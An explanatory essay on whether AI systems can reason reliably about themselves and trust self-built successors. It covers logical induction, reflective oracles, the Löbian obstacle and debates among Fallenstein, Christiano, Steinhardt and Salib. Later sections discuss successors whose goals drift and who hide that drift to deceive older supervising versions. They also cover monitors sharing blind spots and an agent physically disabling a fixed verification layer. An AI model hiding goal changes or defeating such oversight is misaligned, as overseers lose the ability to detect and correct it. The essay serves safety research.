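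Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the principle with a sentence G: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Suppose P(G) is 0.2. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is between 0.1 and 0.3. It is therefore certain that G is true, so P(G) should be 1. If P(G) is instead 0.4, the reasoner is certain that P(G) is above 0.3 and therefore that G is false, so P(G) should be 0. Similar contradictions rule out every value except exactly 0.3.

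This value causes no contradiction because the intervals are *open*, which means they leave out their endpoints. Every open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers slightly below it, so the reasoner can be certain that P(G) lies in all of these intervals without knowing whether P(G) is below 0.3. Yudkowsky describes the reasoner as giving a 30 per cent chance that P(G) is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit over, which agrees with P(G) = 0.3. If the principle also covered *closed* intervals, which include their endpoints, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was exactly 0.3. It would then know that G was false, so P(G) would have to be 0.

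The principle can also hold in only one direction, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains. Suppose the converse held too, so that whenever the reasoner was certain that a probability lay in some open interval, the probability did lie in that interval. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 1". If P(H) were less than 1, the principle would make the reasoner certain of H, so P(H) would be 1. P(H) must therefore be 1. But then the reasoner is certain that P(H) is less than 1, so by the converse P(H) is less than 1, which is a contradiction.

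The proof shows that a suitable P exists but gives no way to calculate it. P's estimates of its own probabilities can each be correct to any degree of precision, but P can't assign a probability of 1 to the statement that it obeys the reflection principle for all sentences, because that leads to a contradiction. Yudkowsky cautioned that the result didn't yet remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would require a computable version of the result and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

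A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found that an agent could obey the principle and still make bad choices. In the example, K is the sentence "P(K) is less than 0.1", which makes P(K) equal to 0.1. The agent can choose option A, which pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, or option B, which always pays 5. Since K has a 90 per cent chance of being false, A is worth 9 on average. However, one possible P makes the agent certain that it will choose B and that K would probably be true if it chose A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it predicted, so it never discovers its mistake. Another participant had met similar problems and concluded that the reflection principle was too weak to constrain beliefs about actions the agent is certain it won't take.

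### Beliefs as market prices

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) presented an algorithm that a computer could run, given enough time. They wanted to describe good reasoning under logical uncertainty in general, and their results about self-knowledge came from that work.

*Logical Induction* treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 60 per cent, anyone can buy or sell shares in it for 60 cents. Each day a theorem prover publishes more proofs, and the reasoner sets new prices. *Traders* are programs that place orders in response to the prices. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit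 while its possible losses don't. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

A trader can correct a mistake without knowing much. If a sentence and its denial both cost 40 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar, even if it does not know what the sentence means.

Traders can also teach the reasoner to recognise theorems long before anyone proves them. Suppose a simple program writes out a new theorem every day, each of which takes the theorem prover years to reach, and the reasoner always prices these theorems at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the proof, make 40 cents, and buy another. By repeating this, it can make unlimited money without ever risking more than 60 cents. A logical inductor can't allow this, so it must eventually price each new theorem at close to a dollar on the day it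 appears.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares this to the mathematician Hardy's trust in Ramanujan, who was famous for stating remarkable results without proof. In the comparison, Hardy proves enough of these results to begin trusting the rest, including some he could not prove himself.

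The algorithm simulates the traders. Each day it looks for prices at which their combined orders would earn no more than a set limit, however the unproved sentences turn out. The limit is half a dollar on the first day and halves each day after that, so the combined winnings can never exceed one dollar. Such prices always exist because each trader must change its orders gradually as prices change.

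### What the market learns about itself

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns about its own beliefs, even though self-knowledge isn't part of its definition. This happens because its prices come from a program, and a language that can describe programs can express claims such as "on day 500, this sentence will cost more than 70 cents". Traders can buy and sell shares in these claims like any others. If its probabilities follow a pattern that someone could write down efficiently, the inductor comes to believe that the pattern holds, and it comes to disbelieve patterns that don't hold. Its errors shrink towards zero over time.

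The forecaster described at the start says "99 per cent" whenever someone asks whether one of its forecasts is right. If its forecasts were about mathematics and some efficient program could pick out many of the bad ones, it could not be a logical inductor. A trader could use the program to sell shares in the claims that those forecasts were right, at 99 cents each, and keep nearly all the money. The forecaster would have to lower its prices or lose money without limit.

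The market can still price paradoxical sentences. Suppose each day has its own sentence, "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents. The following table uses invented prices to show how this could happen.

| Day | Price in cents | Is the sentence true? | Profit in cents from buying one share |
|---|---|---|---|
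| 1 | 50 | Yes | 50 |
| 2 | 95 | No | −95 |
| 3 | 70 | Yes | 30 |
| 1,001 | 79.9998 | Yes | 20.0002 |
| 1,002 | 80.0001 | No | −80.0001 |
| 1,003 | 79.9999 | Yes | 20.0001 |
| 1,004 | 79.9998 | Yes | 20.0002 |
| 1,005 | 79.9999 | Yes | 20.0001 |

On the first three days, the price is far enough from 80 cents for traders to tell whether it is too high or too low and profit from this. By day 1,001 it is so close that they can't. Four of the last five sentences are true, so a trader that bought a share in each would spend almost exactly four dollars and get four dollars back. In the long run, the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80 per cent, so a price of 80 cents is fair.

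This result depends on the rule that traders must change their orders gradually. A trader that could buy one share at any price below 80 cents and sell one at any other price would make at least 20 cents every day, however close the price came to 80. A permitted trader might buy one share at 79 cents, half a share at 79.5 and none at 80, then start selling above 80. The market can therefore settle at exactly 80 cents. As in the 2013 result, the reasoner avoids the paradox by knowing its own probabilities very precisely but not exactly.

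A logical inductor also comes to trust its future beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give that sentence later. If it expects to be 90 per cent confident tomorrow, it is already about 90 per cent confident today. Garrabrant and colleagues showed with an example that this match alone doesn't amount to trust. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence a 50 per cent chance, and is certain that tomorrow it will work out the answer and then believe the opposite. The probability it expects to give tomorrow still averages 50 per cent, but it doesn't trust tomorrow's belief.

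They therefore proved a stronger result, which says roughly:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) is above p) is at least about p.

Suppose the inductor now gives a claim about some long calculation a 20 per cent chance of being true. On the condition that it will be more than 95 per cent confident of the claim next year, it now gives the claim a chance of at least about 95 per cent, because it treats its future confidence as well founded.

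Paradoxical sentences, such as "next year I will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent", are an exception. If the inductor supposes that next year's probability will be exactly 50 per cent, the sentence must be false, so the inductor gives it almost no chance. If it supposes only that the probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 50 per cent. Christiano's reasoner likewise overruled its own opinion once it knew exactly what that opinion was.

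The inductor also learns to trust the axioms it uses. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor that learns from its proofs becomes nearly certain that no proof shorter than a trillion trillion symbols, or any other length a program can calculate, contains a contradiction. It never becomes certain that no proof of any length contains one. It can learn to trust stronger systems in the same limited way, whereas each agent in the descending chain could approve only systems weaker than its own.

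Garrabrant and colleagues required only that a computer can calculate a logical inductor's beliefs and that no efficient trader can exploit them. Self-knowledge and self-trust follow from these two requirements, so the algorithm needs no separate part for reasoning about itself. This is the strongest formal support for the parity claim. If a reasoner kept making errors about itself that an efficient program could detect, a trader could exploit them as easily as errors about prime numbers, and the reasoner would fail a general test of reasoning.

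But the test, like Christiano's standard for a human-level reasoner, covers sentences about the reasoner from the start. If the market offered shares only in claims about chemistry, no trader could profit from the reasoner's mistakes about itself, and those mistakes could last forever. The theorems support Christiano's argument by showing that a computable reasoner can meet a standard this broad in the long run without contradicting itself, which was far from obvious after the work of Gödel, Löb and Tarski.

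### Reasoning about others of the same kind

Two reasoners run into similar difficulties if each tries to predict the other exactly. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) approached this problem with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device mentioned earlier, which answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult it.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 50 per cent, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program's chance of outputting 1 is exactly 50 per cent, and the rules let the oracle answer at random in such borderline cases.

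An agent with a reflective oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents with the same oracle, which AIXI, as explained earlier, can't do. Classical game theory ordinarily starts by listing the players and treating them differently from everything else. Fallenstein and colleagues derived it using agents that need no such list, because they treat other agents as parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

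*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach to agents that learn about one another by playing. A player has a *grain of truth* if it gives some probability to what the other players will really do. With a grain of truth, players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. Before then, they can learn from one another's habits, so a player whose opponent usually plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will tend to play paper. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, like the approximate versions of AIXI described earlier. According to the paper, this is enough to make a link with real reasoners "at least distantly plausible".

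It describes the assumption that all the players use the same oracle as harder to justify. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road with no rule about which side to use. One oracle might fit a world where everybody keeps left, and another a world where everybody keeps right. If the drivers consult different oracles, both may reason flawlessly and still crash. Reflective oracles therefore support the parity claim less than logical inductors do. They show that a very capable reasoner can coherently include agents like itself in its picture of the world, but the theory supplies a special device for this and assumes that everyone has the same one.

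### From good estimates to trusted successors

The theorems about logical inductors describe what happens eventually, and there is no general way to calculate how long that will take. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. All the theorems would therefore still hold if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense, including the prices of every sentence about itself. The theorems give no guarantee to a system that has to decide this year whether to run a successor.

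The results on self-knowledge also concern endless series of similar sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the inductor will have learned by a particular day how a particular sentence relates to its own beliefs. A decision to hand control to a much more capable successor may be made only once. The theorems offer little help with such a decision unless it belongs to a pattern the inductor has already learned.

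A logical inductor doesn't make decisions, even about which problems to think about. If someone urgently needs to know whether a program is safe, there is no obvious way to make the inductor concentrate on it. Garrabrant and colleagues also couldn't guarantee that an inductor would have reasonable beliefs about actions it will reject, the weakness that led the agent in the earlier example to take 5 instead of an option worth 9. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses rational choice itself, because the leading theories assume an agent that can carry out every relevant calculation before it decides.

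Even an agent with good estimates and a sound way of choosing would face another difficulty, because new evidence may overturn its estimates. If the agent instead proves that a design is safe, every later version that accepts the same axioms can accept the proof, since a valid proof stays valid.

Suppose an agent approves a design only if it is at least 90 per cent confident that the design is safe. It is now 95 per cent confident. It estimates that further testing has a 90 per cent chance of raising its confidence to 99 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of lowering it to 59 per cent. Weighted by probability, these outcomes average 95 per cent, so the agent expects no overall change in its confidence and may fully trust what it will believe after the tests. There is still a 10 per cent chance that it will withdraw its approval. If each of ten successive versions of the agent independently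 had the same chance of withdrawing it, the approval would survive all ten only about 35 per cent of the time.

Withdrawing approval is sensible if the tests reveal a fault. But it rules out an argument that a proof-based agent could hope to use, in which the agent approves a rule, shows that its successor will approve it for the same reasons, and concludes that every later successor will too. Suppose the rule is to let humans switch the system off. An agent that relies on estimates may think the rule is right without being able to conclude that its successors will always agree. It can conclude only that if they change their minds, they will probably have good reasons. That is less reassuring to people who want the rule to last, and it assumes that the successors reason as well as the agent expects its future self to.

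An agent may even want to prevent some changes of mind that follow from sound evidence. Suppose a rich man can reliably predict what the agent would do, and he is about to toss a coin. If it lands tails, he will ask the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands heads, he will give the agent 100 dollars, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 45 dollars on average, half of 100 minus half of 10. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses 10 dollars. An agent that acts on its latest evidence will then refuse to pay, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that will pay.

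*Updateless decision theory* removes this reason. An agent that follows it chooses the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived and keeps to it afterwards, so it would pay without needing to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues studied several versions of this theory in 2025 and sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that one such agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided that its initial probabilities are coherent and it is *logically omniscient*, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows.

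Assuming logical omniscience removes much of the problem that logical induction was meant to address. Suppose the rich man bets on whether the millionth digit of π is even instead of tossing a coin. An ordinary reasoner can decide what to do before calculating the digit, and may regret the decision afterwards. A logically omniscient agent knows the digit from the start, so thinking never changes its mind. A theorem about such agents therefore doesn't cover conclusions that a real reasoner withdraws because it has thought for longer. *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to replace omniscience with a single condition on a logical inductor, under which one of the theorem's other assumptions comes to hold on average as the inductor learns.

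Researchers have been trying to combine tiling with logical induction for some years. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, a post from August 2018, begins by assuming that an agent expects the same utility from "I take an action" as from the action it will actually take. A logical inductor would probably satisfy this assumption, because a trader could profit from any difference between the two by buying the cheaper and selling the more expensive before the agent acted. Demski's *seeking collaborators* (November 2024) presents tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. At that time, researchers had only a limited tiling result for logical inductors.

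Demski later planned to apply this question to people and AI. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project that represents human progress in science and philosophy as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it relates a single inductor's earlier beliefs to its later ones. Two inductors that learn from the same axioms will eventually agree about everything those axioms prove or disprove, but they can disagree for ever about sentences the axioms leave undecided.

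## Judging whether a successor will keep the same goals

A reasoner that trusts its own later conclusions to be true needs to know more before it hands its work to a successor, because the successor could draw only true conclusions and still use them for a purpose its maker would reject. Suppose the electricity trader described earlier builds a faster trader that forecasts prices perfectly but sends the profits to a broker instead of the hospital. The better it forecasts, the more the hospital loses. The maker therefore has to judge the successor's *fidelity*, the degree to which it keeps both the maker's goals and the soundness of its reasoning.

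### Knowing the aim without knowing the moves

In 1997, IBM's programmers let their chess computer Deep Blue play the world champion, Garry Kasparov, even though they couldn't predict its moves. But they knew how it searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win and play well. They approved the design because of its aims and methods, which makes this a simple case of Vingean reflection.

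*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes how an observer might form a belief about an agent's goal without seeing its design. If the results of the agent's past actions can be described briefly, the observer can guess that those results are the agent's goal and expect similar ones in future. In a very simple game such as noughts and crosses, the observer may also already know the best moves, so a smarter player cannot surprise them.

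This method is weak because the same results can fit several goals. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world. Each key opened one chest, and the AI earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so the AI did well by collecting every key. The researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Someone who watched only the training could not have told whether the AI's goal was to open chests or to collect keys.

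Salib argues that an AI would have the same trouble with its own successor. Suppose training rewards a system for making paper clips, and the system comes to value bending metal into the shape of paper clips, because that is what earned the rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with exactly the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and comes to value casting. It is an improvement by the official measure but a failure by the first system's own standards. The two systems have different goals despite having the same reward, and those goals lie somewhere among billions of numbers that neither system can interpret. The first system therefore can't check whether its successor shares its goals, because it doesn't know what its own goals are.

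Even an exact copy of a system can pursue a different goal. If the first system values "the metal that I bend", its copy values the metal that the copy bends, and the two compete for the same steel. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

Standard decision theory is little help to a maker because it describes an agent that has already worked out everything its information implies, including what its successor would do. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper on the subject, gives this as a reason to study agents that use formal proofs. It says that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proof, but that proof was the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

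### How much risk each change can carry

The more successors will follow, the surer a designer needs to be about each one. If ten successors are built in turn, and each change has an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goals, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6 per cent. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, the designer can limit the risk from each change to 0.1 per cent.

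| Number of changes | Total risk at 1% per change | Risk allowed per change for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 100 billion |

In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview by Luke Muehlhauser, Fallenstein considered a system that would rewrite itself billions of times. Fallenstein said that a risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be sufficient for a 99 per cent chance of success, but not strictly necessary.

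Extremely high confidence in every change isn't strictly necessary, because the risks need not be equal. A designer could allow a risk of 0.5 per cent on the first change, 0.25 per cent on the second, and halve the allowance for each later one, and the total would never exceed 1 per cent. But the allowance shrinks quickly, to about one in 100 billion by the thirtieth change. Fallenstein's main point, that most of the changes in a very long series need extremely high confidence, still holds.

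Failures may also tend to happen together. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had suggested using a *martingale*, which he described as a statistical process that correlates its failures with one another. Suppose, for example, that the only danger is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw in the method the AI uses to check its changes. If the method is sound, every change is safe, so the total risk is at most 1 per cent whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion. Fallenstein accepted that the idea gave some extra flexibility, but thought the AI would still need some way to become extremely confident about most changes. In the example, someone has to be 99 per cent sure that the method works for every change the AI will ever consider.

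Christiano thinks it is misleading to talk about billions of changes. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argues that once AI systems do most of the work of designing AI, a few changes will make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each multiply to 1.3¹⁰, about 13.8 times the original efficiency. He therefore thinks that even the most extreme case would involve only tens of changes.

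This greatly affects what testing can establish. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a rate below one in 100 billion, the tester needs about 300 billion failure-free trials.

A critic could reply that each 30 per cent improvement consists of many tiny changes. If a billion equal changes produced the whole 13.8-fold gain, each would add only about 0.00000026 per cent. Christiano answers that developers can collect small changes and release them together. Waiting for a 30 per cent gain slows them by less than a quarter, because even just before the release they are working at 100/130, or 77 per cent, of the speed they could have had. He adds that ordinary software also consists of many small features. It often fails, but far less often than it would if each feature carried a separate risk, because failures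 in related features tend to have common causes.

Christiano's smaller number of changes relaxes the standard for each one, but the maker can still be wrong about whether a change meets it. Suppose the maker believes that each of ten changes is 99.9 per cent safe, but two of them are only 80 per cent safe. It expects a 99 per cent chance of getting through all ten, but the real chance is about 63 per cent. In a short series, a couple of bad estimates do far more harm than the accumulation of tiny risks. The estimation argument depends on the maker's estimates being as good as ours, which again needs to be justified.

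### Watching successors or proving things about them

Christiano expects ordinary testing to provide most of the confidence a maker needs, because only an unusual kind of bug is dangerous. Most bugs make a program crash or work badly, so its developers notice them. The dangerous kind leaves the program behaving almost exactly as intended but changes its goals, which also gives the program a reason to hide the change. He thinks developers can avoid this kind of bug much more easily than bugs in general.

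Older versions can also watch newer ones at work. A successor would presumably have to calculate when deception was worth the risk before it deceived anyone, and an older version could look for that calculation. If several systems supervise the successor, an unforeseen situation is unlikely to make them all fail at once. Three supervisors that each miss one deception in ten would together miss only one in 1,000 if their misses were independent. But supervisors descended from one original system might all have the same blind spot, in which case they would together miss one in ten.

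Christiano contrasts this with computer security, where attackers search for the rare case that breaks a program. He thinks AI design generally has no such adversary. The closest thing to one is the AI's own drive to achieve its goals, and he doubts that this is similar enough to matter.

In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein argued that experiments can't settle what an AI most needs to know before rewriting itself. Even early on, the AI has to consider what the rewrite will lead to after it has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. It can't simulate that future without already having the future system's resources. It therefore needs abstract reasoning in which it can place extreme confidence, and the only kind Fallenstein knew of was machine-checked proof.

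Fallenstein did not expect an AI to prove everything. A cosmic ray can always hit a transistor, so no proof guarantees what a physical computer will do. The AI would prove how its program behaves on an ideal computer, then use probability and error correction to deal with real hardware. Where mistakes are easy to recover from, as in processing images, the AI could rely on experience to judge that its methods work well, and prove only something more modest, such as a limit on how many steps they take. It would not rely on experience in this way for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep its goals.

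Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scales badly and takes a lot of computing and human labour, including the work of correctly specifying what the program should do. Fallenstein expected future AI systems to be smarter than people and not to tire of tedious proofs. Their designers could also give them intuitions about code that, unlike human intuitions, translate easily into proofs. On this view, designers could make an AI better than people at reasoning about its own program.

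The two also discussed whether people already modify themselves safely. Muehlhauser had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which changed how he weighed evidence but, as far as anyone knows, not his brain's basic learning processes. Fallenstein thought a self-improving AI would make changes far larger than those that separate humans from chimpanzees. People change their minds about environmentalism, but they don't come to believe that morality requires every household tool to be triangular, while a redesigned mind might end up with values that strange.

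In an online exchange after the interview, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a *whole-brain emulation* of himself, a detailed computer simulation of his brain. The emulation tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values, and it judges each change by careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected that the emulation would either end up broken or with very different values, or realise that it couldn't reach the necessary confidence and stop long before a billion changes. Fallenstein knew of no way to reach that confidence on most changes except formal proof, but said that a convincing argument that another way exists would make the Löbian obstacle seem less important.

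Steinhardt did not think this captured their disagreement. His main objection was that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and lacked concrete examples, while his own experience with AI and program verification suggested the opposite conclusion. An AI chooses its successors, so it can choose ones that are easy to check. For instance, it could sort all possible states of the world into a limited number of groups, then list and check every move between groups that a successor might cause.

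Fallenstein replied that such methods suit a single program but not a long line of programs in which each builds the next. The first AI can't examine the millionth, because it would not understand the design. It can only rely on a general principle that each AI in the line builds only safe successors because its predecessor did, and an AI that reasons by proof then runs into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein suggested that Steinhardt's real view was that human reasoning makes it likely that some other safe method exists, one closer to human thought than to logic. Steinhardt said this was essentially right.

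The thought experiment is persuasive in large part because it involves so many changes. If the emulation needed only 20, it could accept a risk of about one in 2,000 on each. It could also practise on copies of itself and ask other people to examine the results. A one-in-2,000 risk is still a demanding standard for changes to a brain, but it is no longer obvious that careful human reasoning could not meet it.

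Another participant described a case in which some changes are easier to judge than others. A robot bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module vetoes any plan with a real chance of pressing the button. The robot then gets permission to rewrite its own program, subject to the same veto. A faster method of sorting lists should be easy to approve, since it puts any list in the same order as the old method. A cleverer planner would be much harder to approve, because it is installed to produce different plans.

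### What success at theorems leaves untested

By November 2014, Fallenstein accepted much of Christiano's case. Fallenstein now thought that a limited form of self-improvement, starting with an agent like A in the estimation argument, had a good chance of working without a proof at every step. Fallenstein also required the agent's design to be clean enough for its makers, and therefore the agent, to understand how it works, a condition Christiano had not mentioned.

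This agent makes ten or twenty improvements of about 30 per cent each, and twenty would multiply its efficiency by about 190. Each version keeps running after it builds the next one and watches it work. If the older version notices bad reasoning or a plan to deceive it, it shuts the new version down and repairs the fault. Fallenstein conceded that the older versions need not be able to prevent every fault if they could detect the harmful ones. The last version could then design a reasoner reliable enough for a full intelligence explosion. Fallenstein did not think watching new versions would be reliable enough during the explosion.

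The remaining disagreement was whether the first agent's builders could have good reason to trust its goals and its reasoning on untested problems. For many subjects, formal proof could give them one. For example, a system writing a reliable database program can choose its methods by informal judgement and then prove that the finished program does what it should. Fallenstein knew of no equally strong check on philosophical reasoning, such as deciding whether to accept a new axiom. Trusting the agent's philosophy as much as people trust a team of human researchers would be enough, but Fallenstein wasn't sure how anyone could reach even that level of trust in time.

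Fallenstein reports that Yudkowsky worried much more about the system's goals than about its reasoning. Yudkowsky initially expected that if the system described at the start proved fifty theorems that impressed top mathematicians and then started an intelligence explosion, the resulting superintelligence would keep the system's original goals, whether or not people liked them. Fallenstein thought Yudkowsky's reason was that proving such theorems is so difficult and varied that a system with a serious weakness anywhere would probably fail at some part of it. This argument is a version of the parity claim based on observed performance instead of a definition.

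Fallenstein answered with the two examples described earlier, ontological crises and giving up a Cartesian boundary. A system can prove theorems about prime numbers for years without finding out that there are no prime numbers, or that "prime" was a confused idea. An agent acting in the world may make that kind of discovery about the things its goal refers to. If the electricity trader's goal is to increase the number of dollars in the hospital's account, and the country replaces the dollar with a new currency, the trader has to work out whether it was meant to care about dollars or about what they could buy, and its record of proofs doesn't indicate how it will decide.

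The theorem-proving system is also not part of the problems it solves, so its theorems would still be true if someone unplugged it. But an agent that builds a successor has to consider that the successor might alter the machine they both run on. According to Fallenstein, these examples changed Yudkowsky's mind significantly.

A more varied set of tests would help, and Fallenstein suggested several. The builders could give the system small artificial versions of both problems, or secretly add bad patterns of reasoning to its memory and see whether it rejects them. They could also ask how it would act in hypothetical situations and check its answers against their understanding of its design. The system should also be able to undo every conclusion it had drawn from a method it later found to be bad. Fallenstein thought a system that did as well on all this as a very clever person might be trustworthy,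 but still feared that the real world would differ too much from the tests.

The tests would also omit the most important task. In Christiano's scheme, the first agent has to check whether the next three generations reason well about later agents, which are designing the system for the intelligence explosion. At that point, the builders could follow only the outline of the agent's reasoning.

Fallenstein was more optimistic about checking the agent's goals. In a clean design, the builders might find a part of memory labelled "goals" and see that the rest of the system works to achieve whatever that part contains. A large neural network has no such labelled part, which is the difficulty Salib raises with his paper-clip example. Fallenstein's concession therefore applies to systems that people understand much better than they do trained networks.

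### A verifier that users can replace

Yudkowsky had another reason for studying self-reference, according to a comment under Fallenstein's post that is apparently Fallenstein's own. He expected AI programs to improve themselves in small ways long before they reached human level, much as programmers already rely on *compilers*, which translate readable code into machine instructions. The commenter suggests that this kind of help may not require the programs to trust themselves, as long as people control a small layer that the programs can't change.

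Milawa, a theorem prover, begins with a small *verifier*, a program that checks proofs. Suppose this verifier accepts only very simple steps, so that simplifying one algebraic formula takes a thousand lines. A user who wants shorter proofs can write a second verifier that accepts the whole simplification as one step. Before Milawa switches to the second verifier, the user must prove that every theorem it accepts also has a longer proof that the first verifier would accept. The first verifier checks this proof. The user can later replace the second verifier with a third in the same way.

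The user's proof compares the two verifiers. It doesn't have to show that either accepts only true statements, so it avoids the principle "if the system proves P, then P is true", which Löb's theorem prevents the system from proving in general. The proof also doesn't address how a third verifier will replace the second, because neither verifier makes that decision. A separate, fixed part of Milawa makes the switch whenever the current verifier accepts the required proof.

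If the second verifier contained its own rule for installing a third, the first proof would have to cover that rule too. The user would need to prove that any third verifier is safe if the second accepts a proof of its safety. This brings back the Löbian obstacle, which the fixed part avoids by moving the decision outside the programs being judged.

Every new verifier is faithful to the first in one precisely defined respect, but Milawa can't revise the rule for replacing verifiers or give priority to some other property, because its makers fixed these in advance. According to the comment, such an arrangement is adequate for a system that helps programmers but very problematic for one that acts in the world. It ties every successor to the same basic design, and it assumes that nothing in the world can interfere with the fixed layer. An agent with physical tools could damage the computer that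 runs the layer, or build a new machine without one.

### Seeing a danger before being able to remove it

A system may develop the ability to judge a successor in parts. Salib distinguishes three: improving oneself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning the result. A system can acquire these in six different orders, and the order affects how it behaves.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the system does |
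|---|---|
| Improve, see the danger, align | Improves itself until it sees the danger, then pauses |
| Improve, align, see the danger | Improves itself without pausing |
| See the danger, improve, align | Waits until it can align the result |
| See the danger, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
| Align, see the danger, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can |
| Align, improve, see the danger | Improves itself as soon as it can |

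Salib thinks systems will most probably see the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and learn to align the result last. To see the danger, a system only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also takes advanced skill in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because far more ways to build a capable system produce the wrong goals than the right ones, so anyone looking for a safe way will probably find many unsafe ones first.

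He finds the same pattern among humans, far more of whom can see the danger than can advance the state of the art in AI. He also noted in May 2024 that the language model GPT-4 could explain the danger but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Newer systems have long since overtaken GPT-4, but his argument about the relative difficulty of the three tasks does not depend on that observation.

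Salib infers that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems have any influence over it. If people do the improving, progress could continue even if the systems would prefer that it stop, so rapid progress alone would not refute him. He also assumes that general ability grows along something like a single scale, so that systems usually master easier problems before harder ones. He admits this could be wrong, and anyone who doubts the parity claim has a reason to question the assumption. If abilities can develop separately, a task's difficulty is a weaker guide to when a system will master it.

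Explaining why successors in general might be dangerous is also much easier than recognising that a particular successor is. Someone who lectures well on fraud can still be deceived into signing a fraudulent contract. Salib's evidence about people and GPT-4 mostly concerns explaining the general danger. A system that understands only that could still be sure that the successor it had designed was an exception, and build it.

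The order in which Salib expects these abilities to appear doesn't contradict Christiano's version of the parity claim. Christiano requires a system to judge its successors as well as people would, and people can't yet align a much more capable system either. A human-level reasoner that saw the danger and declined to build a successor would be acting as a careful person would in its position. It would count against parity only if it judged its successors less well than people who knew as much about AI as it did.

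### When no single system improves itself

The discussion so far has assumed that one agent examines its successor and decides whether to build it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) instead describes AI development as a collection of *services*, separate systems that each perform a particular task. One service might design training methods while others write benchmarks, design chips or test finished products. If together they automate more and more of AI research, AI technology can improve at an accelerating rate without any one system rewriting itself.

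Drexler thinks people find this hard to imagine because they model AI on humans, who learn and work with the same brain. Developers routinely separate learning from working. A company can collect data from a fleet of self-driving cars that covers millions of miles a day, train a new driving system at a central site, test it, and install it in every car. The program in each car doesn't need to learn anything on the road, let alone be able to design its replacement. Developers could build an agent that transformed itself by doing all of this internally, but Drexler argues that it would be harder to build, would offer little in return, and isn't necessary for AI development.

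This is a second way a system could be generally competent without reasoning about itself. The services together might be able to do any intellectual task, although no single service has a description of the whole or assesses whether the whole should trust itself. Whether this is a counterexample to the parity claim depends on what counts as the reasoner. No single service qualifies, because each is too narrow. The whole collection may qualify, but it would then reason about itself through the services that test other services, criticise proposed designs and monitor systems in use.

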